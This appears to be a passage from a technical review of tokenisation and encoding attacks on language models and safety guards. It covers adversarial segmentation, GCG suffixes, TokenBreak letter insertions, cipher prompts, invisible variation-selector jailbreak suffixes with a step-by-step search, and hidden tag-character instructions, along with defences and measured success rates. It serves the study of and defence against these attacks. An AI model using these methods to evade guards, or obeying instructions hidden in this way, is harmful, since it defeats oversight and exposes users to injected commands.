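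### Why refusals might fail when understanding doesn't

Geh and colleagues attribute the results to the difference in scale between pretraining and safety training. In pretraining, a model sees so much text that it learns to associate some of a word's meaning with other ways of segmenting it. Safety training comes later and uses much less data, nearly all of it in canonical form. The model therefore learns to refuse the canonical version of a request, but this refusal carries over only partly to other tokenisations. The researchers conclude that developers may need to build safety into pretraining.

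Zheng and colleagues found evidence for part of this account when they asked Llama 3.1 8B to repeat words it received in non-canonical tokens. The base model, which had only been pretrained, got 90.8 per cent right, and the instruction-tuned version got 92.0 per cent. Most of the ability to recognise these words evidently comes from pretraining.

But the base models couldn't give sensible replies to prompts split into single characters. One answered a recipe request with a sentence that began "I aam glade tio hear". The ability to reply fluently appeared during instruction tuning, the later stage in which models learn to answer requests. Zheng and colleagues traced it to the chat format. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model without the template that separates a question from its answer, common English words fell from 78.6 to 7.0 per cent of its output.

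They suggest that both kinds of model treat the strange tokens as misspellings. When asked to choose between a real misspelling and a correctly spelled word in non-canonical tokens, the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B picked the misspelling 48.2 and 55.8 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The base model continues in the same garbled style, but the tuned model has learned that its reply is a separate turn and need not imitate the prompt.

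The small amount of data used in later training can't be the whole reason why refusals transfer badly to non-canonical prompts. Instruction tuning also uses relatively little data in canonical form, yet the habit of answering fluently carries over. Perhaps refusals transfer less well because they depend on recognising particular content, which is harder when the words look misspelled, whereas a fluent reply is right for every prompt. Researchers could test this by comparing re-segmented requests with requests that contain real spelling mistakes.

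### How a model puts the words back together

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, studied how three models process text split into single characters. At each layer, they compared the hidden state at every character with the embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary and kept the five closest matches. They counted a canonical token as recovered if it appeared among these matches anywhere in the prompt. If a question has ten different canonical tokens and seven appear among a layer's matches, the recovery score for that layer is 70 per cent.

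| Model | Highest recovery score, range over four benchmarks | Loss of accuracy with single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 95.7–96.8% | 3.5–7.8 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.1–55.4% | 2.3–9.1 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.9–71.2% | 30.8–35.8 points |

To test whether the models use the words found in their hidden states, the researchers removed each word's component from the hidden states at its characters, from a chosen layer onwards. Accuracy fell sharply when the removal began in the early layers, but hardly changed when it began late. In another test, they prevented the characters of a word from exchanging information through attention, the mechanism that lets a model combine information from different positions. Doing this in the early layers reduced both word recovery and accuracy. The models evidently assemble words early and then rely on them to answer.

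The number of words each model recovered doesn't explain the differences in how much accuracy they lost. Qwen recovered fewer words than Llama but lost far less accuracy. Timing may matter more, since Llama recovered only about a quarter of the words in its early layers and recovered most of the rest too late to help.

These experiments used ordinary questions, so they don't test refusals. They do make the jailbreaks harder to explain in one respect, because a model that has rebuilt a harmful word should have what it needs to refuse. Perhaps a partial reconstruction is enough to answer a request but too weak to trigger a refusal.

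### Training on many segmentations

If training only on canonical sequences causes the weakness, training on varied segmentations should reduce it. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to answer questions about the letters in words, then attacked it with a version of the greedy search that looks for segmentations leading to wrong answers.

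After fine-tuning on canonical sequences, the model answered 94 per cent of the questions correctly in their canonical form, but only 6.1 per cent under attack. Fine-tuning it instead on segmentations drawn uniformly at a fixed distance from the canonical one raised accuracy under attack to 69.6 per cent. This training had little effect on accuracy with canonical input and doesn't slow the finished model.

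How training segmentations are chosen affects the protection they give. StochasTok, an earlier method, repeatedly splits a token into two smaller ones, so it can't split "revolution" into re, vol and ution unless revol or volution is also in the vocabulary. Training with StochasTok protected well against random segmentations but less well against the search, which can exploit segmentations left out of training.

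The experiment supports the idea that behaviour learned by fine-tuning on canonical sequences can fail on other sequences. It doesn't show whether refusals fail in this way, because the researchers tested only question answering, and questions about letters are unusually sensitive to segmentation. A direct test would give two copies of a model the same safety training, one with canonical sequences and the other with varied ones, and compare how often they refuse.

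Such training may not need to cover every language. Ghosh and Jyothi found that fine-tuning on several segmentations of English text also made models more robust in other languages.

### Does re-encoding stop the attack?

An operator who receives token identifiers can decode them to text and re-encode it. Geh and colleagues write that this solves the problem completely if the tokeniser is one-to-one, but that most tokenisers in use are not. In Gemma 2, for example, identifiers 330 and 235317 both decode to the letter q. Geh and colleagues count 8,381 pairs of tokens that decode to the same string in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3.

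These duplicates don't seem to defeat the defence. In the notation of the first section, τ is the encoder and κ the decoder. Every segmentation v of a string x decodes to x, so

τ(κ(v)) = τ(x).

The right-hand side is the canonical tokenisation of x, and it doesn't depend on which v the attacker chose. Whichever identifier for q the attacker sends, the decoder writes "q" and the encoder then produces the identifier it normally uses for q in that position. Re-encoding discards the attacker's choice of duplicate, as the operator intends. The defence requires only that the encoder always give the same output for the same text, as byte-pair encoding does. The tokeniser would need to be one-to-one only if the operator wanted to recover the submitted tokens exactly.

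The large counts also make duplicates seem more numerous than they are, because they are counts of pairs. A group of n tokens that share a string contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a single group of 788 tokens would contain 310,078 pairs, more than Llama 3's total. Many of the duplicate tokens may be fragments of multi-byte characters, which often decode to the same replacement symbol when decoded on their own.

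If the operator decodes and re-encodes a whole conversation at once, users can again forge turns by typing chat markers. The operator therefore has to re-encode each message separately, with an encoder that can't produce control tokens.

If operators rejected every token sequence that changes when re-encoded, they would also block some honest users. Models sometimes generate non-canonical tokens themselves, so a user who sent such a reply back as part of a conversation would be rejected. Operators can avoid this problem by replacing the sequence with its canonical form.

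Re-encoding removes only the part of an attack that depends on how the text is split into tokens. If an attack combined AutoDAN with AdvTok, re-encoding would remove AdvTok's segmentation but leave AutoDAN's altered text in place.

### Who can submit token identifiers

Most users of commercial models can't use adversarial tokenisation, because the services accept only text. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolkit for research on jailbreaks, points out that many hosted services take a list of messages with roles and do the formatting as well as the tokenisation themselves. Many also withhold the reply probabilities that the greedy search needs.

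People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can submit any token sequence, and the developer cannot make them re-encode it. They can also remove the model's refusals by changing its weights. Training is the only defence the developer controls for these models.

Some model-hosting services accept token identifiers, so an attacker with a copy of the same open-weight model could run the search locally and submit the result. The operator can stop this by re-encoding the input or accepting only text, but Geh and colleagues note that some users need token-level access for fine-tuning or computing embeddings.

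Unusual segmentations can also improve a model's answers. Llama 3.1's tokeniser divides long numbers into groups of three digits from the left. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right instead, as people do with thousands separators, the 8B model's accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5 to 70.2 per cent. A service that re-encodes everything would prevent this use as well.

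### Optimised suffixes that text can't produce

Whether text can produce a given token sequence also matters for GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. GCG appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and repeatedly replaces individual tokens to make a compliant reply more probable. It selects promising replacements using the model's gradients, which estimate how a small change in each embedding would affect that probability. The finished suffix often looks like gibberish.

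Unlike AdvTok, GCG changes the text, so its suffixes can work on services that accept only strings. But the search operates on tokens, and some of the sequences it finds can't survive conversion to text and back. Text can produce a sequence v only if

τ(κ(v)) = v.

With the toy tokeniser, a suffix made of the tokens u and g fails this test, because "ug" encodes as the single token ug. The same problem can occur where a suffix joins the rest of the prompt. The token ug passes the test by itself, but if the text before it ends in h, the encoder will merge the two into hug, and the model will receive a sequence that the search never evaluated.

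Earlier software checked only the suffix. *AdversariaLLM* encodes the whole conversation and compares it with the intended token sequence, so it also detects tokens that merge between the suffix and the text around it. In 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidate prompts, this check rejected 56.4 per cent of candidates and the older one 54.7 per cent. The average difference is small, but it affected 94 per cent of the runs, and in some cases up to 15 per cent of the candidates that passed the older check could not be produced from any text.

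More than half of the candidates therefore fail either test, and a study that omits the test could report successful attacks that no user of a text-only service could carry out. GCG can still be harmful when this filter is applied, because its search can discard the candidates that fail and continue with the rest. AdvTok can't do this, because every non-canonical segmentation fails the test by definition and the canonical one is just the original request.

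The new filter and other corrections, such as to the handling of spaces and end-of-turn tokens, increased GCG's success rate by up to 28 per cent on some models. Researchers who use faulty software may thus underestimate an attack as well as overestimate it. They may also underestimate GCG if they always put the optimised tokens at the end of the prompt. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) found that also trying them at the beginning can substantially increase the success rate, including on models other than the one used for the search.

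### Random re-segmentation as a defence

Before AdvTok, researchers had treated re-segmentation as a defence against adversarial prompts. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Jain and others on simple defences as an early example. The defence splits the incoming text unpredictably before the model receives it. One method, BPE-dropout, runs byte-pair encoding but skips each merge with a chosen probability. A GCG suffix depends on a precise sequence of tokens, so splitting those tokens may disrupt it, while ordinary words remain understandable.

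Random splitting also lowers performance when there is no attack. OLMo 2 7B lost more than a quarter of its performance at the level of splitting that Zheng and colleagues tested, and the results from Ghosh and Jyothi suggest that users of some languages would be affected more than others. BPE-dropout with a low probability stays closer to the canonical tokenisation and reduces performance less, but it also leaves more of an adversarial suffix intact.

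Random re-segmentation could also weaken the model's refusals. In the single-request test by Geh and colleagues, random segmentations of a plainly harmful request tended to get more compliant replies than the canonical one. An operator who re-segments every prompt to disrupt GCG would be giving the model non-canonical input that ordinary users otherwise couldn't submit. Before using this defence, the operator should check how the model responds to randomly segmented harmful requests that contain no suffix.

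## TokenBreak and encoded prompts: changed spelling, preserved meaning

Adversarial tokenisation requires the ability to submit token identifiers, but anyone with a text box can change the spelling of a prompt. The new spelling produces different tokens, so the attack doesn't need two strings to become the same model input. It succeeds if the target model still recovers the original meaning but the guard does not. The changes range from one extra letter to a cipher that alters every word.

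### One extra letter

Kieran Evans and two colleagues at HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found that a guard stopped flagging a known prompt injection when they put an "f" in front of the word "instructions". The altered word looks like a typing error, and most readers would ignore the extra letter. But it changes the tokens, as Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025), in *The TokenBreak Attack*, show for the three main algorithms:

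| Algorithm | Tokens for "instructions" | Tokens for "finstructions" |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | instructions | fin, struct, ions |
| WordPiece | instructions | fins, truct, ions |
| Unigram | instructions | "instruction" survives as one token |

When "instruction" is changed to "finstruction", byte-pair encoding presumably forms "fin" before it can join "in" to "struct", so the token "instruction" can't form. WordPiece starts with the longest match, "fins", which uses up the first three letters of "instruction".

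Unigram compares whole segmentations, so an extra letter at the start doesn't commit it to a bad split. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "f" has probability 1/1,000, "instruction" 1/20,000, "s" 1/50, "fin" 1/10,000, "struct" 1/20,000 and "ions" 1/10,000. The two candidates are:

- f + instruction + s: 1/1,000 × 1/20,000 × 1/50 = 1 in a billion
- fin + struct + ions: 1/10,000 × 1/20,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 2,000 billion

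The first split is 2,000 times as probable, so the tokeniser splits off the stray "f" and keeps "instruction" as one token. A classifier that has learned to treat that token as a sign of an attack still receives it. With the other two algorithms, the classifier would have to recognise the word from fragments.

### The test of nine classifiers

HiddenLayer's technical paper, *TokenBreak*, measures how often such additions work against classifiers that detect prompt injections, toxic language and spam. For each of these three tasks, the researchers attacked one classifier that uses WordPiece, one that uses byte-pair encoding and one that uses Unigram, with 1,000 samples each. The attack succeeded 55.62 per cent of the time on average against the WordPiece classifiers and between 2.09 and 25.26 per cent of the time against the byte-pair ones. It never succeeded against the Unigram classifiers.

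These rates measure how often the guard fails, but an attack also needs a recipient who understands the altered text. A person reading spam or a toxic comment can easily ignore a stray letter, but prompt injections target language models, and there is little evidence on how models handle the altered text. HiddenLayer tried a few altered prompts on Qwen3 0.6B, a small Alibaba model, and found that it treated them like the originals. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the model did nothing undesirable in response. Larger models would probably cope at least as well with one wrong letter, but a handful of examples can't show how often an altered injection would take effect.

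The paper also proposes a defence for operators who don't want to replace a vulnerable classifier. A Unigram tokeniser segments the text first, and software then converts the pieces into tokens the classifier knows. In "Finstructions", "instruction" would stay in one piece. The defence reduced the attack's average success rate from 33.09 to 12.63 per cent and needed no retraining. An operator would still have to check the classifier's accuracy on ordinary text, because its developers trained it on a different segmentation.

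### Is the tokeniser the cause?

Evans and colleagues write that "the root cause lies in the tokenizer" and advise operators to choose classifiers that use Unigram. Their experiment doesn't establish that cause, because it includes only one classifier for each combination of task and tokenisation algorithm. Among the families HiddenLayer examined, BERT and DistilBERT use WordPiece, RoBERTa uses byte-pair encoding, and DeBERTa-v2 and v3 use Unigram. These families also differ in architecture and pretraining. HiddenLayer says it could correctly predict from a classifier's family whether the attack would work, but this doesn't separate the tokenizer's effect from the effects of architecture and pretraining.

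The best evidence that segmentation matters comes from the proposed defence, which prevented about 62 per cent of the successful attacks by changing only how the text is split, without altering the classifier's weights. Other results suggest that segmentation is only part of the explanation. The attack's success rate varied twelvefold across the three byte-pair classifiers, although they all use the same algorithm. Qwen3 also uses byte-pair encoding, so it probably received the altered words in fragments too, yet it still interpreted them correctly. An added letter seems to defeat a classifier that depends heavily on a few whole tokens and has learned little about their fragments.

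A better-controlled comparison comes from Altıntaş and colleagues, whose fourteen models differ only in their tokenisers. They measured the relative loss of accuracy when questions contained errors:

loss = (accuracy on clean text − accuracy on altered text) / accuracy on clean text.

Loss here means the fraction of its original accuracy that a model loses, so a drop from 90 to 80 per cent is a loss of 0.11. For English questions with spelling and grammar mistakes, the loss was 0.11 with multilingual BERT's WordPiece tokeniser and 0.10 with XGLM's Unigram tokeniser. The nine models that clearly use byte-pair encoding ranged from 0.05 to 0.18. Unigram therefore gave no general protection against mistakes. But the errors in these multiple-choice questions were natural, not chosen to break up a keyword, so Unigram could still have an advantage against that attack.

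Guards with the same type of tokeniser can also differ greatly in robustness. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) attacked six guards in two ways. One set of attacks changed words or letters step by step, using the guard's responses to choose the next change. The other applied fixed alterations, such as replacing letters with digits. The table shows how often three guards from the DeBERTa family labelled altered prompt injections as harmless.

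| Guard | Step-by-step changes | Fixed disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, version 1 | 95.18% | 77.32% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 67.87% | 20.26% |
| Meta Prompt Guard, version 1 | 2.76% | 70.44% |

Both versions of Protect AI's guard start from the same DeBERTa model, so the large improvement against fixed disguises must come mainly from later training. Prompt Guard's 2.76 per cent may make it look better than it is, because its first version also tended to flag harmless text. An altered prompt could count as a success even if the target model didn't interpret it correctly, and many of the changes replaced whole words, which TokenBreak doesn't do. Even so, an operator who chose a guard only for its Unigram tokeniser could get any of these results.

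Researchers could settle the question by training one architecture three times on the same examples, changing only the segmentation algorithm, and then searching for the added letters that work best against each copy.

### How Prompt Guard 2 loses words despite Unigram

Prompt Guard 2 uses Unigram segmentation, but Chester misled it by adding words. This doesn't contradict HiddenLayer's result of zero, because the two attacks add different things and Prompt Guard 2 deletes spaces before segmentation.

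To hide a keyword from a Unigram tokeniser, an attacker has to make another split more probable. If the tokeniser preserves word boundaries, the extra letters must usually turn the keyword into another familiar word. For example, adding "s" to "table" gives "stable", which hides "table" from the target as well as the guard, so the attack fails. Once the guard deletes spaces, the extra letters can come from a separate word. In "car pet shop", "car" can hide "pet" from the guard by forming "carpet", while the target still receives "pet" as a separate word.

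Chester's hyphens also defeat Unigram because they break up the keyword, whereas HiddenLayer's attack adds letters only at the start of a word and leaves the rest intact. Chester also gave a hyphenated prompt to OpenAI's o3 and argued that such a large model could easily reconstruct it. He doubted that this mattered much in practice because he expected people to put Prompt Guard in front of smaller models that might not understand the prompt either.

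### Ciphers and text encodings

A cipher or encoding changes every word. In a Caesar cipher that shifts each letter forward three places, "teapot" becomes "whdsrw". Base64, which programmers use to send files through systems that accept only text, converts every three bytes into four characters, each representing six bits. It turns "teapot" into "dGVhcG90". Both operations are reversible, so even an injective tokeniser can't help a guard that is unable to decode the text.

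The target model has to decode encoded prompts too, and older models often couldn't. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) tested whether chat models could hold a conversation in a letter-substitution cipher. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 produced vague answers or gibberish, useless to an attacker. More capable models could converse in the cipher, and some complied with harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash complied in all five attempts, and GPT-5.5 in one of five.

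Models evidently don't automatically get better at refusing as they get better at decoding. Rivasseau suggests that an unfamiliar way of communicating can weaken safety training while leaving intact the more basic tendency to answer questions. This explanation resembles the one Geh and colleagues give for adversarial tokenisation, but five attempts per model are too few to test it.

Rivasseau had switched off the models' written reasoning. With reasoning on, the models first translated the request into English, and the cipher alone no longer stopped them from refusing. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, returns an error if a user tries to switch reasoning off. Compulsory reasoning protects the target model, but a separate guard that checks only the encoded messages still can't recognise their content.

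Stronger models also keep more of their ability when answering prompts written in cipher. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put harmless biology and science questions into 28 jailbreak formats, 19 of which used ciphers. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 per cent of its normal performance on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7 per cent. The researchers linked much of the difference to decoding. In a sample of transcripts from three models, decoding success correlated strongly with correct answers (r = 0.793), and Opus 4.5 decoded four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

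Zhu and colleagues found, however, that most of the disguises got almost none of their 25 harmful biology requests past Anthropic's own classifier, which checks the model's reply along with the prompt. Some complex ciphers evaded it in 52 to 92 per cent of cases but reduced the models' performance by about a third. If newer models decode such ciphers more easily, attackers will lose less performance by using them.

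### Why guards miss encoded prompts

A guard may miss an encoded prompt because it fails to recover the meaning, or because it recovers the meaning but still labels the prompt safe. The first failure calls for a more capable guard or a program that decodes the text beforehand. More safety training could correct the second.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tried to tell these failures apart in Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and WildGuard (7 billion). They trained a probe on each guard's hidden states to separate 100 harmful prompts from 100 harmless ones on the same topics, all in plain text. They then applied the probe, without retraining it, to the prompts in 19 disguises. If it could still separate the two groups, the guard had apparently recovered some of the content.

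The probes passed every check for only four disguises on each guard, and these were light ones, such as lookalike letters or reordered words. Before any checks, they seemed to work for 17 disguises on one guard and 12 on the other. But the harmful and harmless prompts differed in length, even after encoding, so a probe could score well by responding to length alone. Allowing for this reduced the counts to six and seven. The researchers also required the probe to do clearly better than it did on ciphers that the guard's underlying model couldn't decode at all, which reduced both counts to four.

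Neither guard blocked more than 2 of the 100 harmful prompts in any real cipher. Zhang and colleagues count these cases as unmeasured rather than as failures to decode, because a linear probe may miss information that the guard holds in a more complicated form. Their firmest result is for text with invisible characters between the letters. Even on prompts left out of their training, the probes found harmful content in 8 prompts per 100 that one guard labelled safe and 7 per 100 for the other, so an inability to decode can't explain every miss.

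A larger guard would not necessarily close the gap. Altıntaş and colleagues trained models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters with the same tokeniser. Their average losses on altered text were 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22, so a more than twentyfold increase in size helped only a little. These models had no instruction tuning and did no written reasoning, both of which may matter more than size for deciphering altered text.

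Even a guard that can decode a cipher may not have enough time to do it. Fairoze and colleagues distinguish this lack of resources from a lack of capability. They build on a theorem that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no filter that runs much faster than its target can catch every disguised prompt. The proof uses a specially constructed target model, so it doesn't show how often real filters fail. In their experiments, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, used as a guard, detected all of the encoded attacks but took 70 times as long as a fast classifier.

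### Counting characters per token

An operator can often detect a cipher without decoding it. Byte-pair encoding gives long tokens to strings that were frequent in its training text. Encoded text contains few such strings, so the tokeniser splits it into many short tokens. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) therefore flags a prompt if its average number of characters per token is below a threshold.

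One example is a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. GPT-4o's tokeniser splits the original into 128 tokens, or 4.79 characters per token. After a three-letter Caesar shift, the same passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.09 per token. The filter's threshold for this tokeniser is 2.92, so it passes the original and flags the enciphered version.

The researchers, who work at the software company JFrog, collected about 20,000 English prompts and disguised each in five ways: as reversed text, Base64, a Caesar cipher, binary code, and "leetspeak", which replaces some letters with digits. They measured how well the filter separated the originals from each type of disguised prompt.

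| Tokeniser | Threshold | Accuracy on reversed text | Accuracy on each other disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.1% | 99.4% |

The filter adds almost no computation, because the software has to tokenise the prompt anyway. It also separated the groups better than perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text and requires running that model. According to Zychlinski and Kainan, the filter works on texts as short as about three tokens.

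Despite the filter's high accuracy, most of its alarms could be false if disguised prompts are rare. For each tokeniser, accuracy is the same on four very different disguises, probably because nearly all the errors are the same ordinary prompts each time. If so, an error rate of 0.4 per cent would mean flagging about 0.8 per cent of ordinary prompts, since each comparison has equal numbers of ordinary and disguised ones. Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are disguised. The filter would catch nearly all of those but also flag about 800 ordinary prompts, so about eight in nine alarms would be false. The researchers also chose each threshold on the dataset they used to measure accuracy, so the error rate on new prompts could be higher.

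Other languages are a more serious problem, because Chinese and Arabic normally have few characters per token and the filter can't reliably tell them from encoded English. Zychlinski and Kainan address this by adding GPT-2's tokeniser, which has few tokens for these scripts and splits their characters into fragments. Each fragment, decoded separately, gives at least one character, so the combined output is longer than the original. For example, the three characters of 你好吗 ("how are you") become six tokens, which decode separately to at least six characters. The ratio of decoded length to original length is therefore at least 2, whereas it is 1 for ordinary English and for the five disguises.

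This check identifies the script but not whether the text is disguised, so a cipher that replaces English letters with symbols from another script could pass as a foreign language. The researchers did not test encoded Chinese or Arabic, and they report no results for program code or for languages such as Turkish, which use the Latin alphabet but have long, variable words. Code with many symbols, cryptographic hashes and chemical formulas would probably also have few characters per token.

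Attackers can also surround a short cipher with ordinary text, which raises the average. The paper proposes checking a sliding window of, for example, five tokens. It illustrates this with one prompt but gives no error rate. Each window adds another chance of a false alarm, since a single serial number in a long, harmless prompt might trigger one.

Legitimate users also send encoded text, for instance when they ask for help with a Base64 file or a puzzle. A low count is therefore a better reason to give a prompt a slower check than to block it. If an operator sent 1 per cent of prompts to a guard that took 70 times as long as the usual one, the average checking time would rise by 70 per cent. Sending every prompt to the slow guard would increase it seventyfold.

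The filter would miss disguises made of familiar pieces, such as synonyms, role-play and codes that spell out a message in ordinary words. It would probably also miss HiddenLayer's attack. "Finstructions" has 13 letters and three tokens under byte-pair encoding, or 4.33 characters per token, which is well above all four thresholds.

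## Invisible characters: the same text on screen, different tokens

An attacker can use invisible characters to change a prompt's tokens without changing its appearance, whereas "Finstructions" looks like a typing error and an enciphered prompt looks like gibberish. The many-to-one step here is display, since different strings look the same on screen, but the encoder still gives them different tokens. For example, "teapot" has six code points. Adding a zero-width space (U+200B) after the "a" makes it seven, but the word looks the same.

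If d is the display step and τ the encoder, two such strings s and t satisfy

d(s) = d(t) and τ(s) ≠ τ(t).

An injective encoder guarantees the inequality, even when people can't see the difference.

### Four kinds of hidden change

In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) attacked language software with invisible characters, lookalike letters, and control characters that change text direction or delete text. Boucher's doctoral thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (2024), describes the same experiments more fully.

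Invisible characters include the zero-width space and two "joiners", which control whether neighbouring letters connect. Whether a character is invisible depends on the program. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and found 130 that had no visible effect in any of them.

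Lookalike letters can turn a whole word into the unknown token in a WordPiece filter, and they also cause translation errors. When Boucher gave Google Translate "paypal" with a Cyrillic а, it returned the Russian word for "father".

Direction controls exist because writers mix Hebrew and Arabic, which run from right to left, with languages that run from left to right. An attacker can use these controls to display characters in the reverse of their stored order. In Boucher's example, the screen shows "Send money to account 1234", but the stored digits are 4321, so the French translation names account 4321.

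Deletion controls such as the backspace character let an attacker store an extra letter that some programs hide. They are less practical because most systems don't copy deleted text to the clipboard and most web browsers showed traces of the change in Boucher's tests.

### What the early experiments found

Boucher and colleagues attacked five open-source and three commercial models that translated or classified text. They could only submit text and observe the output. For each text, a search program started with 32 random sets of changes and improved them over at most ten rounds. One change significantly degraded vulnerable models, and three broke most of them.

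In some tests, the attack had to make the model give a particular answer. With up to five changes, it succeeded in as many as 80.0 per cent of attempts on a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. About a third of attempts would have succeeded without any change, because the researchers tried all three possible answers as targets, including the correct one. The highest success rates were 79.2 per cent on an emotion classifier and 90.2 per cent on a model that labels names. The last figure is generous because an attempt counted as a success if just one token got the target label.

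Invisible characters had no effect on the emotion classifier, the name labeller or IBM's filter for toxic comments. Boucher suggests that the training data contained these characters or, more likely for IBM's filter, that the tokeniser ignored them. The tokeniser also better explains the first two results. Those models are DistilBERT and BERT, and BERT's standard clean-up deletes control and format characters, including the three zero-width characters in the test. The altered and original texts therefore become the same input, which helps the defender.

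Boucher later gave article titles to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used GPT-4, and to Google's Bard. Zero-width characters changed 18 to 37 per cent of the web sources the chatbots cited, and lookalike letters changed at least 93 per cent. Direction controls changed all of them, but in that test the chatbots received each title backwards.

### Suffixes made of variation selectors

Unicode has 256 variation selectors, invisible characters that set the form of the character before them. One, for example, turns a plain tick into a coloured emoji. After an ordinary letter they have no visible effect, but copying and pasting usually preserves them.

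Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models*, found that most variation selectors become three tokens in Llama 3.1's tokeniser and four in the five others they examined. Selector 100, for example, becomes tokens 175, 254, 227 and 241 in GPT-4's tokeniser and 254, 227 and 242 in Llama 3.1's. Of the 256 selectors, 240 are stored as four bytes each, and they seldom occur in ordinary text, so the tokenisers have no single token for most of them.

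The researchers used these characters to build jailbreaks. Their search works as follows:

1. Add a random sequence of selectors to the end of a harmful request.
2. Replace ten neighbouring selectors at a random position. Keep the change if it makes the model more likely to start its reply with a chosen word, such as "Sure". Do this 10,000 times.
3. Collect the suffixes and opening words that worked, and use them as starting points for the requests that failed. Run up to five rounds in all.

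The third step compensates for the limited choice of substitutions. GCG can replace any single token in its suffix with almost any other, but replacing a variation selector changes a whole block of tokens, and only 256 blocks are available.

Gao and colleagues tested 50 requests from AdvBench on four open-weight models. The suffix had 1,200 selectors for Llama 3.1 and 800 for the other three.

| Model | Request alone | Random selectors | Optimised selectors |
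|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B v1.5 | 0% | 16% | 100% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 12% | 28% | 100% |

The random suffixes are a useful control, showing that a long run of strange tokens sometimes weakens refusals by itself but that most of the effect comes from the search. An attack counted as a success only if a GPT-4-type judge gave it the highest harmfulness score. The researchers could also sample several replies to the same prompt, so the success rates apply to an attacker who keeps trying. Attacks on Llama 3.1 typically took more attempts than attacks on the other models.

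To explain the results, Gao and colleagues measured how much each token pushed a model towards "Sure" or "Sorry". In their example, the harmful phrase had the most influence in the original request, while the invisible suffix had the most in the altered one. They also show that the suffix moves prompts to a different region of the embedding space, but this is weaker evidence because adding thousands of unusual tokens to a short question would do that whether or not the attack worked.

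The method also achieved a 100 per cent success rate on all four models in a prompt injection test, with 400 selectors and a single round of search. The model was supposed to classify the sentiment of a text, which also contained an instruction to check for spam instead. That instruction was visible, and only the suffix was invisible. The search also targeted the word "Spam", so a success may mean only that the suffix made the model output that word.

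### How practical the suffixes are

All four models are small by current standards, and the newest dates from July 2024. As with AdvTok, the search needs reply probabilities that many commercial services withhold. But an attacker who already has a suffix can submit it through an ordinary text box. Re-encoding the prompt wouldn't remove the suffix, because the selectors are real characters in the text.

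The suffixes are also long. Each selector takes nearly four tokens, so 800 of them add about 3,100 tokens to a one-line question, which is about three-quarters of Llama 2's 4,096-token context window. A program that compares the number of code points with the number of visible characters would easily detect them.

Making the suffix invisible gains an attacker little in a jailbreak, because the harmful request is still readable. A moderator would object to the request with or without the suffix, and a guard that deletes the selectors would be left with the original request. Hidden characters are more useful to an attacker when a person sees harmless text and passes it on to a model.

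### Readable instructions that nobody sees

Invisible characters can also spell out instructions, unlike Gao's suffixes, which carry no message. Security researchers call this ASCII smuggling. The usual method uses Unicode's tag characters, an invisible copy of the ordinary keyboard characters. To convert a letter, a program adds hexadecimal E0000 to its code point, so "tea" changes from U+0074, U+0065, U+0061 to U+E0074, U+E0065, U+E0061. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) notes that almost no font displays these characters, but that several leading models follow instructions written in them.

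Variation selectors can carry hidden text too, because there is one for each of the 256 possible bytes. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* describes a method that needs only two different invisible characters, one for 0 and one for 1. At eight bits per letter, hiding "tea" would take a sequence of 24 invisible characters.

The security researcher Riley Goodside first demonstrated an attack with tag characters on ChatGPT in January 2024, according to Cisco's *Understanding and mitigating Unicode tag prompt injection*. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* reports that by August, Microsoft had mitigated a related flaw in its Copilot assistant. The attack on Copilot had used hidden text to extract users' data through links.

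A BERT-based guard could be useless against this kind of attack. If its clean-up deletes the tag characters, the guard checks only the harmless visible text, while a target model with a byte-level tokeniser also receives the hidden instruction.

### Which models follow hidden text

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested five models on 30 trivia questions, each with an invisible instruction to give a particular wrong answer. Graves hid the instructions using tag characters and a binary code of zero-width characters. Some prompts gave no hint of hidden text, some listed the code points, and others explained how to decode them. The table shows how often the models gave only the hidden answer, averaged over all these conditions.

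| Model | Without a code tool | With a code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
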